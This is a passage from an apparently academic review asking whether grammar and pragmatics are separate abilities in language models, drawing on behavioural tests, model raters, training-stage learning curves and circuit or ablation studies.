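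Sieker and Zarrieß include deduction because people following a conversation have to track what has been established and what follows from it. But logic puzzles don't involve hints or tact, and Mahowald and colleagues would class the task as formal reasoning.

The choice between "a" and "the" depends on context, but textbooks also teach it as grammar, so a model that wrongly writes "a" might lack either grammatical or pragmatic skill. None of the three settings varies power, distance or imposition, so the results don't show whether a model that can recognise a tactless request will avoid making one.

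False presuppositions come closest to ordinary conversation, but speaking and listening required different knowledge. A speaker has to know that a political claim is false to challenge it. The listener's prompt stated the false presupposition, so the listener only had to judge how the answer dealt with it. Some of GPT-4o's 25-point gap on the false claims could therefore come from a lack of political knowledge. As with Charlie's oranges, researchers could test that knowledge separately and count only the claims that the model correctly identifies as false. The listeners also had guidelines explaining each label, while the speakers received no instructions.

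### A game with a hidden number

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, compared comprehension and production in a party game. The speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a short clue. The listener uses the clue to guess the number. For a target of 70, one person wrote "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3. Qiu and colleagues used 100 such problems and recruited 708 people to write clues and guess numbers.

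As listeners, the best models guessed about as accurately as people, and their guesses correlated at over 0.9 with the average human guess. A clue is good if it helps someone else guess the number, so Qiu and colleagues scored clues by the listener's average error. The table compares clues from Qwen3 32B with clues from people, and lower numbers are better.

| Source of the clue | Qwen3 32B guessing | Llama 3 70B guessing | People guessing |
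|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, answering directly | 14.39 | 15.18 | 15.48 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning first | 12.25 | 12.74 | 14.23 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning and checking candidates as a listener | 6.79 | 8.62 | 11.61 |
| People | 9.85 | 8.54 | 8.98 |

For the third row, Qiu and colleagues used a version of the Rational Speech Act framework. They collected 32 candidate clues and favoured those from which a model listener was likely to guess the right number. This reduced human guessers' average error from 14.23 to 11.61. Qwen could evidently tell better clues from worse ones but didn't fully use that ability when writing a clue directly.

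The game is a cleaner test of communication than filling in "a" or "the", but it also depends on world knowledge. For a target of 60 between short and long, Qwen's direct clue was "Jeans", and people guessed 84.4 on average. A person's clue, "Hollywood movie", led to an average guess of 59. Writing the better clue requires knowing how long Hollywood films are compared with other things and predicting how a listener will interpret the comparison. The game also doesn't test tact, because there is no one to offend.

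The table also shows that using a model to evaluate its own clues can be misleading. Qwen's best clues beat people's clues by about three points when Qwen was guessing, but lost by about two and a half when people were guessing. The two sets were almost equally helpful when Llama was guessing.

Shared bias is one explanation, since an association that led Qwen to write a clue would also help Qwen interpret it. The selection of clues also contributed, because the method favoured Qwen clues that worked for a model listener, while Qiu and colleagues tested several human clues for each problem on people and kept the best. Each set therefore had an advantage with the kind of listener used to select it.

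### Can a model mark the answers?

If skill at judging language doesn't always match skill at producing it, a model that writes blunt requests might still grade requests well. The reverse is also possible, since GPT-5 chose every word correctly and then misjudged some of the sentences. Researchers therefore need to test a model as a rater, on the same kind of answers it will grade.

Models are good at labelling explicit features. Yu, Li and colleagues, in *Assessing the potential of LLM assisted annotation for corpus based pragmatics*, found that GPT-4 approached a human coder's accuracy in labelling the components of English apologies. Brocca, Nuzzo and Wang-Kathrein (2026), in *AI-driven speech act annotation*, had ChatGPT-4o label messages in which people cancelled after accepting an invitation. Its agreement with human coders ranged from substantial to almost perfect. When they repeated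 the test seven months later, its results differed somewhat, but its accuracy was still high.

Agreement is lower when a category requires more interpretation. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's coding of 77 refusals with labels that two people had agreed on. Cohen's kappa was 0.93 for apologies but only 0.59 for "normative suggestions", which imply that the user should do something else. For explanations placed before the refusal, which were rare, kappa was 0.55 even though GPT-5.5 matched the human labels 96% of the time.

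Rare categories cause a similar problem in *Empirical Evaluation of Automatic Speech Act Classification*. GPT-4o fine-tuned on the task classified 87% of speech acts correctly, but scored only 67% on a measure that weights rare and common types of speech act equally.

A newer model isn't necessarily better at classifying pragmatic errors. In *PragReST* (2026), models and three people sorted these errors into types. The people agreed with one another in about 84% of cases on average. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them in 82.6% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 77.2%.

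#### Rating appropriateness

Rating how appropriate an answer is takes more social judgment than labelling its parts. Youn, in *AI-based L2 Pragmatic Speaking Assessment*, compared ChatGPT-5 with five trained raters who had scored 50 learners of English on speaking tasks. ChatGPT was more consistent than the human raters, but its estimates of the learners' ability correlated only moderately with the raters' estimates. It focused on explicit features such as set phrases and was inconsistent on less explicit sociopragmatic aspects. A rater like this could score pragmalinguistic competence reliably and still fail to notice when a well-phrased request is one the speaker should not have made.

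Extra training can help a small model learn a rating scale. *Task-Adapted AI Training for L2 Pragmatics Assessment* (2026) used 1,240 spoken requests by American learners of Chinese. Three people rated the requests and gave identical ratings to only 39.4% of them. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen on the requests with identical ratings and tested it on the rest, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ratings. The model might do better on an ordinary sample, because the raters had disagreed about every request in the test.

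Using several models as raters doesn't necessarily remove bias, because they may all have the same one. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, three model raters correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.86, and three human raters at about 0.7. If both groups were rating the same quality and people's ratings just had more random error, the correlation between a model and a person should be about √(0.83 × 0.70) = 0.76, but the reported values ran from 0.59 to 0.70. Part of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from something that people don't take into account, at least when rating grammar and translation.

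Length is a likely source of bias in models' ratings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings to show how models could score requests higher for being longer and still pass the usual tests of agreement with people. Longer requests are often more appropriate, so the bias is hard to see in a correlation. Kishore recommends subtracting the human score from the model's score for each request and checking whether the difference grows with length. Running the same model repeatedly with the same prompt wouldn't reveal the bias, because it would be present in every run.

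Researchers could apply the same check to hedging. Zhao and Hawkins found that models kept hedging even when praising a good performance, and a model rater with that habit might give such answers full marks. Researchers can reduce the influence of a rater's own preferences by giving it the expected response, as Gohari Sadr and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 to mark answers about taarof. Researchers should also have people rate some of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the model rater ranks its own family's answers higher than people do, its scores can't be used to compare that family with others.

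## Do grammar and pragmatics arrive at different stages of training?

Language models learn much of their grammar very early in pretraining. Their scores on pragmatic tests rise later, and usually keep rising through instruction tuning and preference training. This difference in timing is weak evidence that grammatical and pragmatic competence are separate abilities, because scores on a harder test of the same ability would also rise later. Training that improves only one of the two would be stronger evidence, but researchers have rarely measured both before and after the same training.

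### What learning curves can show

A learning curve shows how a model's score on a test changes during training. Researchers draw one by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way.

A hypothetical model has a single language ability, *a*, that rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in training text. Two tests measure this ability with two-option questions, so guessing gives 50%. The expected score on a test of difficulty *d* is 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−2(*a* − *d*))). If *a* is 0 after a billion tokens, and *d* is 0 for the easy test and 2 for the hard one, the expected scores are as follows.

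| Training text | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 75% | 51% |
| 10 billion | 94% | 56% |
| 100 billion | 99% | 75% |
| 1 trillion | 99.9% | 94% |

Even in a model with only one ability, grammar would seem to arrive before pragmatics if an easy test of that ability were called "grammar" and a hard one "pragmatics".

As with people, if model A beat model B at grammar but lost at pragmatics, a single ability still couldn't explain both results, unless the difference was random error. It also couldn't explain training that raised one score and left the other unchanged, provided the unchanged score could still have risen. In the table, the easy score hardly changes after 100 billion tokens, but only because it is already close to 100%.

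Learning curves also differ within grammar, so by the standard above, even grammar isn't a single ability. BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical counterpart. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) tested a small GPT-2 model on all 67 BLiMP subtests as it trained on 10 billion tokens. The model learned some kinds of grammar very well but ended far below chance on others, and on one subtest its score rose early and then fell.

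One skill can reach a given score later than another without having started to develop later. *Language acquisition* (2023) sorted 64 tests of linguistic skill into early, middle and late groups. In all three groups, 95% of the tests began to improve within the first 300 training steps, but the groups improved at different speeds. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills reach a fixed score in much the same order across several model families, which we would also expect if some tests were simply harder than others.

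### Grammar and false beliefs in one model family

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compared grammar with a social task during the training of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The social task was the false belief test, in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The model should predict that the first character will look in the old place if she was away during the move, and in the new place if she was watching.

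OLMo 2 scored above 80% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP after 0.05% of its training tokens, but did not beat chance on the false-belief task until 12.5%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say the false-belief task took about 25 times longer, although their percentages imply 250 times. The delay is long by either figure, even though the model only had to beat chance on false beliefs but had to reach 80% on grammar. The BLiMP score then stayed stable, while the false-belief score fluctuated.

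The false belief score also depended heavily on the verb in the question. When asked where the character "goes to get" the object, the seven-billion-parameter model almost always named its real location, so it got 4% of false belief items right and 100% of true belief items, in which the character had seen the object being moved. When asked where she "thinks" the object is, it got 56% and 69% right. The largest model showed the opposite pattern with "thinks", scoring 98% on false belief items and 35% on true belief items.

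Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate "thinks" with being wrong. People make a similar inference, because a speaker who was sure that Bo had gone to the store would normally say that Alex "knows" it. The test therefore partly measured a pragmatic inference from word choice, which the larger model applied even where the story contradicted it.

Pragmatic competence seems to be related to understanding beliefs in models, though the two are different abilities. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 models on 16 pragmatics datasets and 22 datasets about other people's mental states. The models' average scores on the two sets correlated at 0.68. Mental-state scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. The general language score combined BLiMP with a test of whether one sentence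 follows from another. Format may explain some of the difference in prediction, because the pragmatics and mental-state tests were all multiple-choice, while BLiMP compares whole sentences. BLiMP would also be a poor predictor if most of the 48 models had similar scores on it.

When grammar emerges depends on how researchers test it. OLMo 2 models train on roughly 4 to 6 trillion tokens, so 0.05% of training is 2 or 3 billion tokens. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a model began to write well-formed prose only between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching jump in its scores on reasoning and general knowledge. If the two models are comparable, recognising grammatical sentences came before writing them. A fair comparison of grammar and pragmatics would therefore use the same kind of task for both.

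### Does pragmatics need instruction tuning?

An early study, *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), concluded that pragmatic understanding had not yet emerged from pretraining alone. The researchers tested models on 600 exchanges in which an indirect reply means yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday, and he replies that he has to work. The text continues with "which means", and the model is correct if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". For GPT-4 and ChatGPT, whose probabilities weren't available, the researchers used the written answer. They tried six wordings of the prompt and compared the models with people, who averaged 86.2%.

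The models were grouped by their training after pretraining. Some had none, one had further training on dialogue, and others had one of two kinds of instruction tuning. The first kind uses the same instruction for all the examples in a dataset, while the second gives each example its own instruction.

| Further training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–61% | 53–69% |
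| Dialogue | 53% | 53% |
| One instruction per dataset | 56–61% | 47–62% |
| One instruction per example | 60–82% | 74–82% |

GPT-4 did best and reached 86.5% when prompted to reason first, about the same as the average person. But OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained its models, so their advantage could have come from something other than instruction tuning.

Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model allows a fairer comparison because, according to Ruis and colleagues, its two versions differed only in instruction tuning. Without worked examples, the tuned version scored 60.2% and the base version 58.5%. With five examples, they scored 75.4% and 65.1%. The examples helped the tuned version just as much when the answers in them were random, so they must mainly have shown it the answer format. The ten-point gap with five examples is good evidence that instruction tuning helped, though the tuned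 version may have been better at picking up the format as well as the implied meaning.

GPT-4's lead over Cohere's tuned model came mostly from implicatures with conventional meanings that need little context, as when "some" implies "not all". The two models were about equally good at interpreting replies whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "I've gotta get up early" to turn down a nightcap.

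Newer base models score higher. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test without worked examples. OLMo 2 base models scored 71–76% and small Qwen3 base models 64–70%. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 63.8%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3, which is almost 300 times larger. Some of the improvement could come from memorization, since the test items had been public for years. Even so, Ruis and colleagues' results for base models seem to reflect how models were pretrained at the time more than a limit on what pretraining can teach.

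### Scores after each stage

Yu and colleagues also built a test, ALTPRAG, to compare models after pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. Each item gives two replies that say much the same thing in different ways. For example, when one colleague asks another on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?", the two replies are "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

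GPT-4o wrote 1,298 such pairs based on situations from earlier benchmarks, along with reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked the pairs and kept the 650 that all three approved. Asking about each reply separately gave 1,300 items. GPT-4.1 scored the models' explanations out of ten by comparing them with the reference explanations.

Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored around 6 on average. Scores generally rose after instruction tuning, and after preference training they were mostly 8 or higher. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from successive training stages of the same model, and the table shows how often it picked the later one.

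| Model | Instruction-tuned over base | Preference-trained over instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

The largest OLMo 2 model scored lower after instruction tuning. Pretraining also affected scores. The Qwen3 1.7B base model scored 6.48, ahead of the OLMo 2 7B base model at 6.13, perhaps because Qwen3 was trained on about nine times as much text.

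For each preferred explanation, GPT-4.1 also recorded whether it was better at identifying the speaker's goal ("cognitive-pragmatic"), explaining a technique such as irony (pragmalinguistic), or relating the reply to roles and norms (sociopragmatic). Identifying the speaker's goal was the most common reason at every stage and accounted for two thirds of the wins of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B. Sociopragmatic reasons became more common after preference training, and Yu and colleagues conclude that this training makes models more sensitive to social context. But each win was assigned to only one category, so these shares of wins don't measure how good a model was at each kind of reasoning.

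Some of the improvement probably came from better explanations rather than better understanding. In one item, a painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and the brother replies, "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now." The base OLMo 2 7B correctly said that the brother was willing to help. The preference-trained version understood this too but explained the reply more fully, adding that he sounded proactive and considerate.

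Other base-model errors were real misunderstandings. In one example, a guest who arrives two hours late for dinner jokes that it's a good thing she's "fashionably late", and the base model said she was expressing gratitude. Because ALTPRAG requires explanations, it is closer to a test of metapragmatic knowledge than a test of whether a model would choose the right reply itself.

The grading adds some uncertainty because GPT-4.1 was the only grader and another OpenAI model wrote the references. On a sample that two people also scored, GPT-4.1's scores correlated with theirs at 0.65 to 0.85. AI2 did the later training for all the models compared across stages, so another developer's methods might produce a different pattern.

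Yu and colleagues didn't test grammar at each stage. In a separate study, OLMo 2's score on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, levelled off early in pretraining, well before the later stages improved the model's explanations. This suggests that grammar arrives first, but the evidence combines two studies, and the grammar score might also have changed during later training. Later training also didn't help with every social task. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study, it raised the smaller OLMo 2 models' scores on false beliefs but lowered the largest model's score on true beliefs.

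### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge invites researchers to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, comparable to what a child hears. Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, tested eight such models on 2,250 short dialogues. They created the dialogues by expanding a 25-item test in which children heard two puppets answer a question and picked the puppet that gave a silly answer.

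In each dialogue, one answer follows a maxim and the other breaks it. For example, when asked "How do you prefer your tea?", one speaker says "With milk" and the other says "In a cup", which is unhelpful. A model is correct if it gives the higher probability to the answer that follows the maxim. The table shows the average score for four models at each data size, alongside scores for OLMo-1B, an older model trained on 3 trillion tokens, and for children aged about six or seven.

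| Maxim | 10 million words | 100 million words | OLMo-1B | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 48% | 58% | 76% | 58% |
| Avoid redundancy | 47% | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Be truthful | 69% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Be relevant | 61% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Be polite | 63% | 64% | 67% | 93% |

More text helped with four of the maxims but hardly at all with politeness. The children's figures are rough because only eight children took the test, each answering five questions per maxim.

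The politeness scores don't fit the idea of a single pragmatic ability. GPT-2 scored 80% on politeness after training on 10 million words and 76% after 100 million, while OLMo-1B scored 67%. Yet OLMo-1B scored at least 17 points higher than the smaller GPT-2 on every other maxim. With 450 items per maxim, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The scoring method may explain it. When someone asks "Do you like my dress?", the polite answer is "It's pretty" and the rude one is "I hate it". A model trained on many novels and online arguments may give rude answers a high probability because people often write them. It could still identify them as rude if asked to, as the children were.

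Askari and colleagues did not report grammar scores, but the challenge organisers tested models of the same types. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports grammar scores on BLiMP of 69.8% for BabyLlama trained on 10 million words and 69.2% for LTG-BERT trained on 100 million. On the maxims, models of these types and data sizes averaged 62% and 65%, respectively.

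Guessing gives 50% on both tests, and humans score about 89% on BLiMP and 86% on the maxims. Both models had covered about half the distance from guessing to human performance in grammar, while on the maxims BabyLlama had covered a third and LTG-BERT about two fifths. The lag in pragmatics is modest, and could disappear if the children's test is slightly harder for a model than BLiMP. The two studies may also have used different versions of the models.

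The gap between grammar and world knowledge is much clearer. Mueller and colleagues report that the winning model trained on 100 million words scored 86.1% on BLiMP, within 2.5 points of the human score. On a test of basic world knowledge it scored only 58.4%, where guessing gives 50%, and most other entries were even closer to chance. Nobody has published this model's scores on the maxims test. Because its grammar is nearly human and it has little world knowledge, those scores could show how much the test depends on each.

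Full learning curves for small models are now practical. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants must submit checkpoints at fixed intervals, initially every million words. Researchers could run BLiMP and the maxims test on each checkpoint and see whether models with the same grammar score also have the same pragmatics score.

### Training only for pragmatics

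The experiment in *PragReST* comes closest to changing pragmatics alone. A model writes its own practice questions about what speakers mean and discards the half it is least confident about. It then answers the rest using a guide to comparing what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. *PragReST* trains the model to reason this way without the guide, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that the original model judges correct.

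The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, which had already been instruction-tuned. The first three tests measure pragmatics, and the other four check whether the training damaged other abilities.

| Test | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' pragmatics tasks | 81.7% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Ruis and colleagues' yes/no implicatures | 82.7% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Metonymy (a name standing for something associated with it) | 71.8% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
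| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 72.9% | 75.1% | – |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 97.4% | 97.2% | – |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 83.3% | 83.3% | – |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 55.8% | 56.0% | – |

The average gain on the three pragmatics tests was 5.5 points. In three separate training runs, the model's average on each test also rose. The mathematics tests are weak controls, because a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right, and scores on one test were already near 100%. Scores for general knowledge and truthfulness had room to rise. The truthfulness score barely changed, and the general knowledge score rose by two points in this model but fell by one in the smaller Qwen3-8B. The training therefore improved the interpretation of remarks without consistently changing factual knowledge, which would be hard to explain if both depended on a single ability.

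Practice with this kind of question may account for part of the gain, since a control model that had the same training without the comparison of alternatives improved by 3 points on average. Among the models' wrong answers to Hu and colleagues' tasks, the full method reduced literal readings from 30 to 15 but did not reduce inferences that the story didn't support.

Such improvements can be narrow, as two other training methods show. Training Qwen3-8B on another model's explanations of implied meanings raised its score on the yes/no implicatures from 80.3% to 82.8%, but lowered its score on Hu and colleagues' tasks from 73.4% to 69.8%. The training data included altered versions of the yes/no items. Training instead on a dataset of everyday social situations lowered the score on Hu and colleagues' tasks to 67.5% and didn't improve the score on the implicatures.

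*PragReST* reports no grammar scores, so its results separate pragmatics from knowledge more clearly than from grammar. If Qwen3's grammar was already close to perfect, a test like BLiMP could have shown a decline but hardly any improvement. The pragmatics tests, including ALTPRAG, where the score rose from 7.78 to 8.14, also covered only interpretation. A discourse completion task before and after training would show whether a model that got better at taking hints also became more tactful.

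## Do grammar and pragmatics use different mechanisms inside a model?

Research on the internals of language models has not shown that grammar and pragmatics use different mechanisms. Models seem to process grammar somewhat differently from tasks such as recalling facts, but they also process one kind of grammar differently from another. The most direct evidence on pragmatics comes from disabling the parts of a model that respond to stories about people's beliefs. This lowered the model's pragmatics scores, but it may also have damaged its general language ability.

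### Why scores are not enough

Test scores alone can't show whether a model uses the same components for grammar and pragmatics. A model that scores 90% on both a grammar test and a test of understanding hints may use the same components for both or a different set for each. A model that scores 99% on grammar and 60% on hints may still use the same components, because the hints test may be harder.

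In people, some of the best evidence about mechanisms comes from brain damage. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites patients who had lost much of their grammar but could still do complex arithmetic. Patients with the reverse pattern would complete a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs only grammar and damage to another impairs only arithmetic. Unlike with a person's brain, researchers can deliberately disable part of a model and test it before and after.

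### What a circuit is

Current language models consist mostly of two kinds of component, arranged in layers. Attention heads move information from one word to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each word. Each component sends its output to components in later layers. A circuit is a small set of these connections that lets the model do a particular task even when researchers disrupt all the others.

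Hanna and colleagues found circuits by comparing pairs of inputs. A model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", and "is" to "are" after "The key on the cabinet". They ran the model on the first phrase but replaced the signals outside the proposed circuit with those from the second. If the model still preferred "are", the circuit was carrying the information needed to choose the verb.

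They measured how well a circuit works by its faithfulness:

**faithfulness = (circuit's score − altered score) / (whole model's score − altered score)**

Here the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. Suppose it is 0.8 for the whole model on "The keys", −0.7 when every signal comes from "The key", and 0.6 when only the circuit keeps its signals from "The keys". Faithfulness is then (0.6 + 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.87. For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

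They then compared the circuits for different tasks in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. For example, researchers can leave only the subject–verb circuit intact and check whether the model still chooses "she" for Maria.

### Ten tasks, but no pragmatics

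Hanna and colleagues chose five tasks that test formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules and word meanings) and five that test functional competence (the other abilities people need to use the language).

| Group | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" |
| Formal | Pronoun gender | "Maria said that" → "she" |
| Formal | Words that need a negative context | "The customer that the managers liked has" → "never", not "ever" |
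| Formal | Word categories | "Roses are a type of" → "flower" |
| Formal | Forms of invented words | One "trult", two → "trults" |
| Functional | Identifying a recipient | Alice and Bob go shopping, and Alice gives some water to → "Bob" |
| Functional | Tracking objects | Say what is in Box F after reading a list of boxes |
| Functional | Remembering colours | Say what colour the textbook on the table is |
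| Functional | Comparing numbers | Give a year later than 1842 for the end of a war |
| Functional | Recalling facts | "France, whose capital," → "Paris" |

None of these tasks tests pragmatics. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning, which includes pragmatics, because models were generally poor at it and circuits are easiest to find for tasks that a model does well. They studied five models without instruction tuning, each with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

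| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.11 means they share about a fifth of their connections, and 0.15 means about a quarter. That is much more than chance, since two random circuits that each contained 2% of a model's connections would have an overlap of about 0.01. But the formal circuits overlapped with one another only slightly more than with the functional ones, so they didn't form a distinct group.

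Differences in circuit size also limit overlap. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of the connections, and the circuit for colours contained 3.00%. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger, their overlap would be only 0.24.

Cross-task faithfulness separated the formal tasks more clearly than overlap did. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The division became sharper when they repeated the analysis with whole components or individual neurons instead of connections. They argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most, while overlap counts all connections equally.

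The formal tasks had more in common with each other than with the functional ones, but the typical circuit for one formal task recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another.

The wording of the tasks could explain some of these differences. Kisako and colleagues controlled for wording in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models the same arithmetic expression and asked them either to calculate the answer or to write the expression out in words. The two instructions produced different circuits, while calculating with numerals and with number words produced similar ones. The circuits depended more on the task than on the wording. A study of pragmatics could use the same method by giving a model one dialogue and asking either whether the reply is grammatical or what it implies.

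### Disabling units that respond to beliefs

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared models' scores on pragmatics and mental-state tests, and looked for parts of the models that both kinds of test depend on. They borrowed the method for this search from brain imaging, where researchers compare activity during two closely matched tasks.

In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look. In a matching story, a bus route changes after its timetable is printed, and the model has to say what the old timetable shows. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about what someone believes.

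Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded the activity of every unit, meaning each number in a layer's output. They set to zero the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total. For comparison, they disabled the same number of units whose activity differed least. They did this in 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using stories about false beliefs, economic games, irony and deception, and moral responsibility.

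Disabling the selected units lowered scores by 0.25 log-odds on mental-state tests and by 0.30 on pragmatics tests. A fall of 0.30 would take a model from 70% correct to about 63%. But disabling the least responsive units also lowered the pragmatics scores, by about 0.23, so the effect specific to the selected units was only 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.12.

As language controls, Tsvilodub and colleagues again used BLiMP and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on the two together fell by 0.13 (interval −0.10 to 0.35). The interval includes zero, so they report no credible decline, but it also includes a decline as large as the one in pragmatics. They compared the two declines directly and found a difference of 0.17 (interval −0.07 to 0.41). The results therefore don't establish that the units matter more for pragmatics than for language in general.

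The effects also depended heavily on which stories the researchers used to find the units. A negative number in the third column means that disabling the least responsive units did more harm.

| Stories used to find the units | Fall in pragmatics | Fall beyond the comparison units | Fall in language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| False beliefs | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
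| Irony and deception | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Moral responsibility | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

Disabling the units from the economic games had the largest effect on pragmatics, but it was also the only intervention that credibly lowered the language scores. The stories about irony and deception are closest to pragmatics, yet disabling their units harmed pragmatics no more than disabling the comparison units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this result puzzling.

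The shared units may not be specifically social. In 13 of the models, disabling the units identified using false-belief tasks or economic games harmed tracking of which object was in which box about as much as it harmed pragmatics. To follow the story about Tom's keys, a model has to remember both where the keys are and where Tom thinks they are. Many pragmatics items also require tracking people and events.

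Some of the harm may come from the method itself. Hanna and colleagues criticise earlier work that selected units by differences in activity and set them to zero. A few units in a model have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and this selection method tends to pick them. Setting them to zero can disrupt the whole model, whatever they normally do. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) instead altered a very small set of parameters that affected reasoning about other minds, and found that this also damaged language understanding.

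### Making a model more casual

Researchers can also amplify part of a model's activity and see how its language changes. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) does this with informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google.

The study used 8,621 examples of words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, covering 130 words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian. For example, "fire" is literal in a sentence about London 300 years ago but slang in "That movie was straight fire." Because the word is the same in both sentences, a component can't distinguish the two meanings just by recognising slang vocabulary.

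Kialy and colleagues analysed the model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they subtracted the share of literal uses in which it was active from the share of slang uses. One feature was active in 59.9% of the English slang uses and 7.8% of the literal ones. They selected the 100 features with the largest differences in each language.

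At one layer, nine features were among the top 100 linked to slang in all three languages, and at a deeper layer, ten were. Most of the features were specific to one language, with 209 and 210, respectively, appearing on only one language's list. The overlap was unlikely to be a coincidence, because when the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, they never found more than seven shared features.

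To test whether the shared features affected what the model wrote, Kialy and colleagues added the features' combined signal while the model completed sentences. Amplifying the signal made the text more casual, and reversing it made the text more formal. For example, the model continued "Yo, that party was" with "LIT last night!" when the signal was amplified and "a lot of fun" when it was reversed. Text written with greater amplification tended to be less formal in all nine languages tested, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.51. Six of these languages, including Japanese and Amharic, were not used to find the features. Random sets of features, tested only in English and German, had almost no effect.

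This is good evidence that the model has some mechanisms for informality that work across languages. But the features may also track enthusiasm, since many slang meanings express it and the two strongest features promote words such as "awesome" and "coolest". The formality scores came from GPT-4o-mini and correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 overall but only 0.37 in Russian. About 10% of the completions switched language, mostly to English.

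The experiment concerns pragmalinguistic competence more than sociopragmatic competence. It shows that the model can produce casual wording when researchers intervene on its features, but not that it can select such wording when it is suitable. Under the same intervention, it might use slang with a bereaved customer. A discourse completion task could help test whether the features also play a part in social judgment. They would seem to if they became active without intervention when the hearer changed from a professor to a close friend.

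The study also didn't test grammar. The text stayed about equally predictable to language models across the range of amplification used, which suggests that the sentences remained fluent while their formality changed. That fits the idea that grammar and formality can vary separately, but predictability is only a rough substitute for a grammar score.

### What separate mechanisms would prove

Two grammar tasks can share very few mechanisms inside a model. So if researchers found that a model used one circuit for subject–verb agreement and a completely different one for interpreting hints, this would not by itself show that grammar and pragmatics are separate abilities.

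Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical patterns in seven models. For each pattern, they selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they split one pattern's sentences in half, both halves picked out largely the same units, with an average overlap of 63% to 95%. Different patterns often picked out different units. One pair shared only 0.05%, and no unit in any model was selected for all 67 patterns.

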